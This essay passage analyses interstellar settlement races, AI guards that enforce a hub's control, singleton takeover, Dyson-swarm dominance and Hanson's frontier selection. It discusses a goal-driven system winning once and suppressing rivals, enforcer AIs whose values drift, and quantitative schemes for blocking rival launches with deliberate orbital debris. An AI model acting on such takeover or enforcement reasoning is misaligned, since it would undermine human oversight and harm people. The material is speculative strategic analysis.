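It is also unclear what the simulations are for. If two settlements have exactly the same aims, each can pursue them without simulating the other. If their aims differ, a simulation gives neither side a reason to do what the other wants, and they cannot negotiate an agreement without exchanging messages. Some would call the scheme control by ancestors, since it blocks improvements as well as harmful changes. The founders could include a test for improvements, but only if they could describe what counts as one.

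The objection about shared aims goes a little too far, because settlements that want the same thing can still get in each other's way. If two of them each send an expedition to the same empty star, one expedition is wasted. A rule that the nearer settlement goes would prevent this without messages or simulations, because both settlements know the distances. A rule that the settlement with more spare energy goes would be much less reliable, because each knows the other's energy supply only as it was years ago. Distant copies can coordinate perfectly on facts they all have, but they have to guess about anything more recent, and a good simulation might improve the guess.

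### Holding settlements with answers and threats

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) considers how a central AI, which he calls a hub, might hold an empire together if shared aims were not enough. He expects trade in goods to mostly disappear, because advanced settlements could rearrange the matter they had into whatever they needed. Information would still be worth sending, and the hub could offer answers to hard scientific and mathematical questions, new technology, and backup copies of minds. In return, settlements could work on long computations, if the hub was willing to wait thousands or millions of years for the results.

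This gives settlements a reason to cooperate, but probably a weak one. At technological maturity, when a civilization has developed nearly every technology that physics allows, the hub would have few inventions left to offer. Its answers would be valuable only if they took far more computing than a settlement could do alone. The hub would also be slow to cut anyone off, for the same reason as with expiring access codes.

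Tegmark's threats are much harsher. Rome could not move troops quickly to its outer provinces, so it relied on local forces and officials who could punish people on the spot. His hub would do the same with AI guards, made deliberately simple so that they stay loyal. In one example, the hub places a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, near the settlement. A white dwarf explodes as a supernova if its mass rises above about 1.4 times the Sun's, and this one is just below that limit. If the guard finds that the settlement has not paid its monthly tax, it drops enough matter onto the white dwarf to blow up the whole region.

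The guard would need a large reserve of mass. Even if the white dwarf were only a millionth of a solar mass below the limit, setting it off would take about a third of the mass of the Earth. For a whole galaxy, Tegmark suggests placing many dense objects in tight orbits around the central black hole. Smashing them together would produce gas that would fall into the hole and turn it into a quasar, whose radiation might make much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

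A guard like this avoids the wait for a fleet, and its threat is believable because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But a device simple enough to be trusted can check only simple things. A settlement could pay its tax every month for a million years while its values changed completely. A guard able to judge whether the settlement still had the right values would need to understand so much that its own values might drift. The guard can also only destroy a settlement, not correct it, so a false alarm would destroy a loyal one.

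Tegmark leaves open whether cooperation on these scales would depend mainly on benefits or on threats, because physics seems to allow both. Copies that share aims need less of either, but any enforcer meant to protect those aims faces the same problem as the guard.

### Does selection continue inside a single power?

Even if the copying and guarding worked, evolution might eventually undo them. Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2026, after the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) attacked the idea that a superintelligence would probably keep whatever goal it started with, however trivial. The essay accepts that such a mind could exist, but claims that minds that value intelligence for its own sake would tend to outcompete it.

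A singleton is the obvious counterexample, because a system with a trivial goal could win once and then prevent further competition. The author calls this the crux, and answers that winning would not end the need for intelligence. A singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. If it stagnated, it would break up and selection would resume among the pieces, as happened to Rome and the British Empire after each had dominated a smaller world.

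Sceptics replied that a stable singleton might not be so hard to build. The largest organizations on Earth control a growing share of its resources, and one of them might become stable before it expanded into space. They also doubted that selection would always determine a powerful system's goals, especially over a limited time or when another powerful system interferes with it.

The sceptics have the better argument about the old empires, which had mortal rulers, foreign rivals and no means of exact copying. Selection also needs differences that pass from parent to offspring, and in biology these come largely from copying errors. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about computer viruses, which could hardly evolve in a system that corrected nearly every error. Some differences would still arise as AI systems learned different things in different places, but frequent resets would limit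 how many were passed on. The need to police descendants is therefore a real burden, but the essay does not show that the policing would fail.

But the policing has to work nearly everywhere. Suppose one settlement in a million drifts, and its descendants multiply 1% faster than the others in each round of settlement. If nobody interferes, the drifted line outnumbers all the rest after about 1,400 rounds, or 1.4 million years at a thousand years a round. That is a short time for an institution meant to last trillions of years. (An open race between rivals would also select for speed.) The danger is smaller once loyal settlements hold every reachable star, because a drifted line can then expand only by taking someone else's territory.

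The essay lists findings that would count against its position. One would be that AI systems keep their original training goals through large changes in how they understand the world. Experiments could partly test this, but none could last as long as the flight to another star.

### One power, or many that agree?

Since Bostrom counts cultures with fundamentally the same goals as one agency, a galaxy of perfect copies might be one power even if they never communicated. But a singleton must also be able to stop threats to its supremacy, and the copies might not be able to do that even if they agree.

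As long as nothing goes wrong, an outside observer might be unable to tell settlements that belong to one power from independent settlements that happen to agree, since both groups would obey the same laws and divide up new stars by the same rule. A conflict of interest would reveal more. Suppose one settlement could save two others by giving up half its energy. If all three were parts of a single power with impartial aims, it would do so without asking for anything in return. An independent settlement would be more likely to bargain first, and it might hide how much energy it had. Weapons pointed at neighbours would be weaker evidence of separate powers, since even a settlement that shared its neighbours' aims might want protection in case those aims changed.

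An unexpected event would also show the difference between them. Tegmark calculates that a mind the size of a galaxy could have only one galaxy-wide thought every 100,000 years, because its parts would need that long to share information. He expects such a mind to leave quick decisions to smaller, faster parts of itself. A civilization of copies would have to do the same. If the founders had foreseen the event, the settlements could all respond alike within days of learning about it. Otherwise each would have to choose its own response, and it might be 100,000 years before they all knew what the others had chosen.

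The clearest test of whether settlements form one power is whether they can stop a settlement that changes its aims and refuses to change back. If they can, they are a single power by Bostrom's definition, even without a capital. Otherwise, they were already several powers before anyone disagreed. The answer depends largely on whether one star system can conquer another.

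## Who wins a race to settle the stars?

A group doesn't need to conquer stars that it reaches first. If rival groups set out from the same home system, each trying to claim as much of the universe as it can, the result depends on who reaches each place first. Sandberg modeled this contest, assuming that the groups are technologically mature, that they can convert matter entirely into energy, and that nobody can take a claim from whoever arrived first.

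### Trading probes for speed

Suppose a group owns a mass R of raw material. It builds probes out of a fraction f of this mass and converts the rest into energy, which gives it (1 − f)Rc² to spend on launching. The probes weigh fR in total, so bringing them to a Lorentz factor γ takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two energies equal gives

(γ − 1)f = 1 − f, and so γ = 1/f.

Since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), the probes' speed is

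v = c√(1 − f²).

For example, a group might own a million-tonne asteroid and build probes that weigh five tonnes each. If it makes half of the asteroid into probes, it gets 100,000 of them, travelling at 0.866c. If it uses only a tenth, it gets 20,000 probes, travelling at 0.995c. Each probe's five tonnes include fuel for braking, and faster probes need more of it, so even with perfect rockets the faster fleet would deliver only about a twenty-seventh as much payload.

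Equivalently, a fleet's γ equals the group's total resources divided by the total mass of its probes. So if two groups launch fleets of equal mass and one group is 1% richer, its fleet's γ is 1% higher. When the poorer group's probes travel at 0.866c, the richer group's arrive four and a half months earlier at a star 100 light-years away and about 3,800 years earlier at a galaxy a million light-years away.

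The richer group can therefore copy the poorer group's list of targets, send a probe of the same mass to each, and win every time. Even with only 51% of the resources at home, it would take everything elsewhere. Sandberg concludes that the richer group "completely preempts the other group under conditions of transparency".

### What the poorer group can do

Transparency matters because the poorer group could give up most of the targets and send faster probes to the rest. Suppose it has half the richer group's resources and aims for a quarter of the targets. If the richer group has spread its resources evenly over all the targets and its probes fly at 0.866c, the poorer group's probes will fly at 0.968c and reach all of those in its quarter first.

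If the richer group anticipates this, it can match those probes by putting a little over half of its resources into the contested quarter. It can reach the other targets at about 0.66c, so it wins every target, but takes longer. Sandberg infers that hidden information and random choices would matter.

Game theorists study a similar contest, the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders divide their troops among many battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and the larger force wins each battlefield. Any predictable plan is easy to beat, so both commanders do best to randomize. In the standard version, a commander with half as many troops as the enemy still wins a quarter of the battlefields on average. The race is a little different, because a probe takes resources to build even before it moves, but by analogy, secrecy might save the poorer group from losing everything.

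The richer group might notice a secret launch by the poorer group. If it has kept some energy in reserve, it can then send a faster probe. Suppose the poorer group's probe leaves at γ = 4 and the richer group's leaves a year later at γ = 5. By the overtaking rule, the later probe arrives first at any target more than 82 light-years away, so surprise works best for nearby stars.

Extra energy also saves less and less time as both groups approach light speed. At γ = 10, a group with 1% more energy would finish a 100-light-year trip less than four days sooner, so it would lose the race if it launched a week late.

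At some point, extra energy may not make a probe any faster. Sandberg sets one limit at the speed where a dust grain would hit hard enough to break every chemical bond in the probe. For grains of 2.5 micrograms, his formula limits a one-kilogram probe to about 0.63c and a ten-kilogram probe to 0.97c, if both are as tough as diamond. Shields might help. Heat from the thin gas between the stars sets another limit, which depends on the probe's shape. A cube a metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, but a rod a metre long with a front of one square centimetre could go up to γ = 96. Braking may set a lower limit than either, because a probe should not exceed the speed from which its engine can stop it.

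Once both groups' probes travel at the limit, the richer group's only advantage is that it can send more of them. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets, with each side's chances depending on its resources. Both sides then have a reason to launch probes that will probably fail, in case one gets through. The richer group can settle the safe targets as well, while the poorer one has to gamble. Launching first also becomes more tempting, since nothing can overtake a probe already travelling at the limit.

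### Launching now or waiting for faster ships

Below that limit, a group might gain by waiting for better engines. Kennedy (2006) described this incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel*. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) recalls A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus", in which a crew reaches Alpha Centauri and finds that people with faster ships have already settled it.

In a race for distant galaxies, a group loses little by waiting to develop faster ships. Suppose one group leaves at 0.95c, while another spends a million years on research and then leaves at 0.99c. The early group arrives first only within about 23.5 million light-years, after which the late group overtakes it. The region the late group loses is only a few billionths of the volume inside the reachability horizon.

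The region lost to the late group also includes its home galaxy. The group would spend most of those million years surrounded by a rival with billions of stars, and that rival might not let it launch. The overtaking rule assumes that the late group can launch.

Waiting for faster probes makes sense for a group that can decide for everyone, but a group with rivals has to worry that the rivals will leave first. Groups with no part in the research have the least reason to wait, since they may never share in the results. They can leave with slow probes and hope to copy the faster ones later, which is often easier than inventing them. Settling stars also gives them more resources for their own research, and an early launch does not stop anyone from launching faster probes later.

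In Sandberg's model, a richer group should usually wait, unless its advantage in resources is bigger than the gain it expects from better technology. But if everyone waits until technological maturity, the richer group wins everything, so the poorer group does better to leave early and in secret. A richer group that expects this has less reason to wait.

### Settling nearby first

The poorer group might also win by gathering more resources on the way. In Sandberg's example, two groups divide the resources of one solar system 80 to 20 and race to targets 200 light-years away. The richer group leaves at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take 361 years, but it first spreads to nearby stars, uses them as fuel for a much faster launch, and arrives after 214 years.

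This works because the volume a group can settle grows with the cube of the time it spends spreading. After t years at speed v, it has gathered (4π/3)ρv³t³, where ρ is the density of resources. Sandberg sets ρ at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. With his numbers, the best plan is to harvest for about 12 years. By then the group has spread six to seven light-years, a little farther than Barnard's Star, and gained about five solar systems' worth of resources, enough to send the long-range probes at about 0.99c. Harvesting for less than seven years would gather too little to win, and harvesting for more than 40 would give the richer group too long a head start.

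The calculation makes the very generous assumption that the group can use each star's resources as soon as it arrives. Sandberg warns that a long delay could defeat the strategy, and he cites an earlier estimate, made with Armstrong, of about 40 years. Adding that to the poorer group's 214 years gives 254, so it would lose the race in his example. It would win only if the target were more than about 275 light-years away. It would also need its new settlements, several light-years apart, to give up everything they had for a launch that might benefit somebody else.

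Sandberg calls the richer group's choice in this example a major strategic mistake, because it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them and then launched for the distant targets. A small head start in resources is therefore less secure than in the simple model, but a careful leader can still keep it.

Harvesting also helps on much longer trips. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe, so one launched at 0.5c reaches only about 4 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. If it stops every billion years to gather fuel and speed up again, it reaches about 7.5 billion. Stopping helps less when the probe is already close to light speed, so a group with poor engines could make up some of its disadvantage this way.

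Some of the competition might come from undetected alien civilizations. In that case, Sandberg suggests aiming mainly at distances comparable to the typical spacing between civilizations. Nearer targets are probably free but few, and others have probably claimed the farther ones already. If civilizations are rare enough, their fronts would never meet inside the reachability horizon, and a group would compete only with rivals from home.

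### Could the race end at the home star?

Sandberg takes the initial division of resources as given. Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, argues that the struggle over that division matters far more than the race to the stars. He describes three stages. First, somebody might gain control of Earth, probably by having the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where the powers compete for a Dyson swarm around the Sun. The contest extends to the galaxy only if several powers are still competing after that.

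Stone's case for the second stage rests on a swarm doing most of its growing at the very end, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury scheme. Two builders who started at slightly different times would both have very little energy for decades, and then the gap between them would widen quickly. Stone adapted Armstrong and Sandberg's model and found that a small lead gave the first builder about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years.

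He also estimated that if a company spent $500 million to start the loop of mining and energy and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would need about $40 billion of equipment to catch up. It might not be able to build and launch that much in time.

The leader could then use its extra energy to attack the rival's collectors with lasers or missiles. It could also shade them by putting its own collectors closer to the Sun. The rival might respond by moving closer still, and the two would race inwards until their collectors overheated. Stone gives only a 20% chance that anyone could hide the early work, perhaps as asteroid mining or on the far side of the Sun. He doubts the secret would last long, though a short period might be enough.

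To compare the second stage with the third, Stone imagines two powers around 2040. One sends a craft to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri, and the other starts building one at the Sun. The second power can start more cheaply and could probably send probes across the galaxy sooner. If the first power's craft depends on lasers in the solar system, the second could interfere with them. Without the laser meant to slow it down, the craft would fly past Alpha Centauri.

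Stone estimates, from his own judgement rather than a model, that the first stage would determine about 70% of humanity's long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. He also expects a swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, based largely on unpublished work with the Mercury model. When a reader questioned this range, he agreed that it was a subjective opinion.

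Better estimates are hard to find. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult it would be to build projects such as Dyson swarms, even though many forecasts about advanced AI assume that they would follow within a few years. It cites Armstrong and Sandberg's work as a striking example of the engineering involved and calls for similar studies that specify what the AI workers can do.

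Even if Stone's fivefold gap is right, with swarms that double in size every year the second builder would be only 2.3 years behind. If it had its own reserved share of sunlight and raw material, it would reach full size 2.3 years after the leader. The gap becomes permanent if both builders draw on the same supply and that supply runs out while the leader is still five times larger. The leader would then hold five-sixths of the total without using force. So a rule that divided the Sun's energy in advance could matter more than who started first, if somebody could enforce it.

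### Would rivals let a lead open up?

Readers of Stone's argument also objected that machines able to build a swarm could build factories on Earth, so every power that had them would hurry to grow. Waiting a year would be disastrous, so no power with the same technology would wait that long.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast industry can double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Epoch AI cites his design for a simple solar power system that robots could double within weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour, mostly done by machines, might eventually double in days or weeks.

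| Time to double | Gap after a one-year lead | Lead needed for a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years (typical of recent national economies) | 1.02 times | 70 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 2.3 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 10 weeks |
| 1 week | resources run out first | 16 days |

Faster growth makes deliberate waiting less sensible, but it also makes accidental delays more damaging. If industry doubles every month, a power that falls ten weeks behind because of a failed launch or a slow government could end up five times smaller. The readers' objection is convincing about deliberate waiting, but it does not show that rivals would all start within a few weeks of each other. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argued that competition makes slow growth unstable, which is a good reason to expect rivals to try.

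Stone answered that rivals with similar technology might still make different choices. A weaker power could put all its resources into a swarm while the strongest one focused on its economy at home. Another reader thought it very unlikely that anyone could do this secretly, because developing self-replicating factories for deep space would first take a research programme larger than Apollo.

Growth on Earth might also settle the matter before anyone builds a swarm. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady percentage, the ratio between them stays constant. But if AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, growth could speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses the formula

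Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k is the same for everyone. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. When the larger one has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller one has reached only 100. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its lead is about 51 to 1.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it cut back on trade. Davidson thinks a country that led in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during its industrial revolution.

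Davidson sees copying as a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or steal the design. The leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, and its cheap AI labour would be most useful when combined with factories and workers in other countries. He tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort.

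Space could still matter a lot in Davidson's account. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it is unclaimed. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of this energy, which would not increase its lead but could make it permanent. On Earth, poorer countries could eventually catch up once the leader had nothing new left to invent, but not if the leader already owned most of the sunlight. Davidson leaves open whether the competition for space would be winner-takes-all. If it isn't, Stone's second stage would fix each power's share without deciding who came out ahead. Stone accepts that the second stage might matter very little.

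### Can the leader stop others from leaving?

Owning most of the Sun's energy would not by itself stop rivals from launching their own fleets. With 30-gram replicators and fusion brakes, Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic launch takes six hours of a full Dyson swarm's output. A power with five-sixths of the swarm would need about seven hours, and a rival with the other sixth would need 36. Both fleets would travel at 0.8c. Over the three million years to Andromeda, the rival could make up the delay by traveling faster by about one part in a billion.

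With 500-tonne replicators, the same split would put the poorer power about 55,000 years behind, so the weight of the machinery would matter to a leader. But if good replicators are light, the leader would have to stop its rivals from launching at all.

One way to stop rivals from launching might be to fill the space around Earth with debris. Fin Moorhouse studied this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. A rocket leaving Earth spends about eight minutes in the crowded region of low orbit. The expected number of dangerous hits is nσvT, where n is the density of dangerous fragments, σ the rocket's cross-section, v the relative speed and T the time in the region. The chance of avoiding every dangerous hit falls exponentially as this number rises. At present, debris would destroy only about one rocket in two million launches.

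Accidental debris probably wouldn't block launches. When satellites collide, their fragments can hit other satellites in a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Even in a very bad case, Moorhouse expects about 0.25 dangerous hits per launch. Roughly 78% of rockets would still get through, and the cost of a successful launch would rise by at least 28%. Satellites would be at much greater risk because they stay in orbit for years.

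Somebody who released debris on purpose could do better by choosing particles about a millimetre across. Moorhouse's formula gives about ten dangerous hits per launch for 60,000 tonnes of such particles. (His text gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of a slip in converting kilograms to tonnes.) At that rate, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through. Lifting 60,000 tonnes would take 400 flights of a rocket that carries 150 tonnes, and would cost about $60 billion at $1,000 a kilogram. The 60,000-tonne estimate assumes that every particle has the ideal size and every hit is fatal, and Moorhouse thinks the true amount could be 10 to 1,000 times larger.

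Armour is a much better response than sending more rockets. If a shield stopped nine out of ten of those particles, the chance of getting through would rise from 1 in 22,000 to better than 1 in 3. The International Space Station already uses a design in which a thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment and a thicker wall behind it absorbs the spray. Moorhouse calculates that a wall of aluminium less than seven millimetres thick could stop a two-gram fragment at ten kilometres a second. He estimates that the armour would add about ten tonnes to a rocket the size of a Falcon 9. An attacker might find particles that pass through the outer sheet without breaking up, in which case the rocket could need as much as 75 tonnes of armour. Overall, Moorhouse thinks the rockets would be more likely than not to get through.

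The plan has political problems too. To gain anything from it, the leader would first need a base in space that could survive and grow without Earth. It would then have to launch thousands of tonnes of sand-like debris in full view of other countries. They could bomb the launch sites or rush to launch their own craft before the debris blocked the way. If the leader was strong enough to stop them, it might already control Earth and not need the debris.

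Launching the debris from a base on the Moon would be safer for the leader but slower. Rock thrown from the Moon has to lose speed before it can stay in low orbit. Braking gradually against the top of Earth's atmosphere would take three to six months, and most of the debris would probably miss because loose sand cannot steer. The leader could send the debris in powered vehicles instead, but would then need about as many as for a launch from Earth.

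Moorhouse warns that sabotaging launch sites or attacking rockets as they climb, which he did not study, could be far more effective than debris. A rising rocket is large, fragile and easy to see, so armed satellites might need only a small projectile or a short laser burst to destroy it. But the satellites would have to be spread around the whole planet, while a country trying to break through could launch all its rockets at once from one place. Neither debris nor armed satellites around Earth would stop a rival that already had factories on the Moon or among the asteroids, so the leader would have to act before anyone else had built them.

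## Why might an open race favour speed over every other aim?

If nobody can stop rivals from leaving, the race continues beyond the first stars they reach. Each new colony can send out probes, and its descendants can do the same for thousands of generations. Colonies that spread faster reach more of the empty stars first and leave more descendants there, whatever else they care about. Hanson (1998) analysed this process in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* and concluded that colonists at the settlement front would end up valuing mainly whatever kept them at the front.

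The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman expected the opposite. They argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so the societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to build empires. Hanson thought such theories relied too much on intuition. The selection he described also applies to peaceful colonies, because a colony can outrun its neighbours without attacking them.

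His argument needs several assumptions:

- Colonists differ in what they value, or their values can change.
- Colonies have enough autonomy to act on those values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each one goes to whoever lands first.
- The process runs for many generations before the colonists meet anyone else's settlement front.
- Technology has stopped improving, and all colonists have the same technology.

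Hanson defended the third assumption by arguing that a claim would be hard to enforce against probes that travel at a large fraction of light speed. His basic model also treats all star systems as alike and gives each probe only one chance to land.

### How fast can a front move?

Suppose a colony grows for s years and then launches N probes at speed v towards stars x light-years away. The next generation lands s + x/v years after the last one did, so the front moves at

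w = x / (s + x/v).

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) derives the same formula for probes that cross a field of evenly spaced stars. It also accounts for the stars' own motion, which can carry settlements outward faster than very slow probes would. For probes near light speed, that motion makes almost no difference.

Some probes fail on the way. If one in A survives, a colony that launches N probes leaves N/A successors on average. Hanson's leading-edge problem is to choose the length of the stay, the distance, the speed and the toughness of the probes to make w as large as possible while keeping N/A at least 1. The limit on N/A is needed because a line of colonies that averaged less than one successor would die out, however fast its probes flew.

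As a toy case, suppose that probes fly at 0.9c and that their chance of survival falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 light-years. Then A = e^(x/10), and a colony that launches N probes and wants one to survive can aim x = 10 ln N light-years away. The table compares three lengths of stay for a colony that can launch 10 probes after 10 years, 1,000 after 20 or 10,000 after 30.

| Years before launch | Probes launched | Length of each hop | Time per generation | Front speed |
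|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23 light-years | 36 years | 0.65c |
| 20 | 1,000 | 69 light-years | 97 years | 0.71c |
| 30 | 10,000 | 92 light-years | 132 years | 0.70c |

Colonies that leave after 10 years have too few probes to go far, so their line spends 28% of its time standing still. The figure is 21% for colonies that leave after 20 years and 23% for those that leave after 30.

The small difference between 0.71c and 0.70c adds up over long distances. By the time the fastest line had crossed 100,000 light-years, the 30-year line would be about 2,500 light-years behind, and the fastest line would have had first choice of the stars in between.

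### What the fastest colonists do

Hanson's first result is that, at a stable front, on average only one probe from each colony survives to found another colony. If two survived, the colony could have launched a little earlier or aimed a little farther and still kept its line going. A rival that did so would pull ahead, so colonies that averaged two survivors would lose their place at the front. Colonies at the front grow enormously, but they lose nearly all of that growth when their probes fail in flight, as 999 of 1,000 do in the toy case.

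With losses this high, tough probes are extremely valuable. If a better design doubled the distance over which survival falls by a factor of e, a colony could send 32 probes across 69 light-years instead of 1,000 and still expect one to arrive. It would break even if each tougher probe cost about 31 times as much as a plain one. This break-even price is higher for larger launches. By Hanson's calculation, a trillion plain probes are worth the same as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

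Making the probes themselves faster helps less. If energy were the only limit, a colony that could launch 1,000 probes at 0.9c could launch about 590 at 0.95c or 210 at 0.99c. With the same 20-year stay, its front would move at 0.732c in the first case and 0.723c in the second. Faster probes mean fewer launches, and therefore shorter hops and more stops. Dust would make the fastest probes an even worse choice, because each grain hits them harder. The race therefore selects for a fast front rather than the fastest possible probes.

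Hanson also found that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front should not leave a star until growth there starts to slow. In the toy case, a colony's range grows with ln N, so it should maximize (ln N)/s, its average growth rate since landing. Staying longer raises that average as long as current growth is above it, so the colony should leave when current growth has fallen to the average. That happens around year 20, because the colony multiplies its probes a hundredfold in its second decade and only tenfold in its third.

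He suggested that this might apply to our own solar system. Economic growth has sped up over history, and colonists who cared only about the race would wait until growth began to slow. But the first colonists would behave this way only if they already wanted what the race would eventually select for. They would also have to allow for improving technology, which the model leaves out.

### What the race leaves behind

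Most colonists do not stay at the front. A late launch or an unlucky flight puts a colony slightly behind, where many stars are already taken and its probes may find their targets occupied. Hanson calculated that if colonies keep their ancestors' preferences, each generation should stay longer before launching and deliver more probes to the next region. The colonies become more numerous with each generation, but on average they fall further behind.

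Colonists behind the front would still be chasing it, so few would settle down. Those left at a star after the main launch would want to leave as soon as they could, and they would ignore any resource that took a long time to exploit. Hanson therefore expected large amounts of unused starlight, gas and dust behind the front, along with a few untouched star systems.

Hanson compared a race to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. The model does not predict that a race would burn up everything, although the paper's title may suggest it. How much a race would destroy depends on how much of the universe can be used up as easily as kindling.

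In 1998, Hanson assumed that projects such as collecting most of a star's light would take too long to interest colonists in a hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury scheme would do it within decades. If they are right, starlight can be collected quickly enough to be useful in a race, and colonists at the front might well stay long enough to build a swarm. They would still move on rather than wait for later, slower growth.

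Much of Hanson's interest was in the quiet region behind the front. It meant that an alien wave might have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left it looking natural. Astronomers could test this idea, which predicts a wall of activity at some distance from us, a shortage nearby of the resources that support fast growth, and perhaps some rubbish and the remains of failed probes.

Hanson thought his most serious omission might be slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could follow behind the first. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space. Colonists who never tried to win the race could therefore end up with a lot of territory, provided the first wave left enough for them to live on.

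### Who would live behind the front?

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) described the same race without the equations. (A hardscrapple life is a tough one without comforts.) Colonists at the front spend very little on luxuries, grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to a star system after they leave. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

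This chapter describes a much more active region behind the front. Hanson now thought it likely that some colonies would not use all their resources to chase the front, and that the people or machines who stayed behind would give up on catching it. If a few stayed at every star, they would soon develop the whole region. Even if they stayed at only a few stars, they could send probes to the empty ones nearby and fill the region only a little later.

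The race selects only weakly against keeping a small share of resources for those who stay. Suppose that every colony in the toy case's 20-year line keeps 1% for them, so that it launches 990 probes instead of 1,000. After 100,000 light-years, this line would trail one that kept nothing by only about 30 light-years, less than half a hop. Random delays could easily matter more than that. A line that kept half of its resources would trail by about 2,250 light-years and lose its place at the front.

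Hanson also assumed that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The first colonists who decided to stay could therefore keep what they had. Their aims would come from their ancestors at the front and from whatever made some colonists stop, and he thought the resulting behaviour could be "somewhat arbitrary". So even if colonists at the front favoured speed over every other aim, most of the settled volume might belong to colonists who wanted something else.

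Hanson suggested that an intense race might select for close cooperation within "threads", groups of colonies that stretch back from the front along the path their ancestors took. Members of a thread would keep outsiders out and agree on targets, so they would lose probes to congestion only along the thread's edges. Competition for speed could therefore produce cooperating groups rather than billions of colonies acting alone. However, Hanson did not model threads, and distance would make it hard to keep a wide one together.

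### Toads and beetles at the edge

Biologists have measured selection of this kind in animals. In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawai'i to Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, to control insect pests. As the toads spread west across the tropics, their front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 toads and found that the distance toads moved each day rose from about 20 metres to about 200 during this spread.

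They explain this partly by *spatial sorting*. The toads that travel farthest reach the edge first, so they breed with each other there, and their young set out from the edge. The edge is also uncrowded, which favours toads that reproduce quickly. In *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report that toads from the edge pass on their faster pace to their offspring.

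The toads did not speed up everywhere. Their southern front, where the nights are colder, moves at less than 10 kilometres a year. In Hawai'i, where toads had little empty habitat to spread into and moving between damp places was risky, they still travel only short distances.

Field studies cannot easily separate evolution from the effects of the landscape, so Ochocki and Miller (2017) ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*. They let 18 populations of bean beetles spread for ten generations along rows of identical dishes joined by tubes. In half the populations, they shuffled the beetles between dishes every generation, without changing the number in each dish, so that fast beetles could not gather at the edge. The unshuffled populations spread 8.9% farther on average.

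However, the variance in speed among the unshuffled populations was 41 times as large, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Ochocki and Miller think this was because one or two beetles often founded the outermost dishes, so chance had a large effect on which genes survived there. A similar experiment with 57 populations, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (2017), also found higher and more variable speeds. Colonies at Hanson's front would be prone to the same effects of chance, since each one grows from a single surviving probe. But a very wide front with many separate lineages would make the fast ones more likely to win overall.

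Even among animals, selection for speed can be hard to detect. *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion* found only a weak sign of it in the flight distance of a beetle used for biological control. This may be because the beetle was poorly adapted to the places it was entering, which slowed its spread.

The comparison with probes has other limits. Toads cannot correct copying errors in their genes, as probes could in their instructions, or decide to run for a thousand generations and then settle down. The toads' front also more than tripled its speed, whereas a front already moving at 0.71c can gain only 40% before it reaches the speed of light.

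### When the argument fails

The race can reshape colonists' aims only if it lasts for many generations. In the toy case, a front takes about 1,450 hops to cross 100,000 light-years. If probes could make the same trip without stopping, selection would hardly have time to act. Hanson ruled this out by assuming that no probe could reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on such direct flights, which keep the number of generations to two or three.

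They disagree mainly about how dangerous the trip is. At the toy case's loss rate, getting one probe across 100,000 light-years would take e^10,000 launches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 probes for the farthest galaxies implies that the chance of survival falls by a factor of e only about every 4 billion light-years. There may be few cases between these two because, as Sandberg points out, the number of spare probes needed rises so steeply with distance that a trip tends to be either fairly safe or hardly worth attempting.

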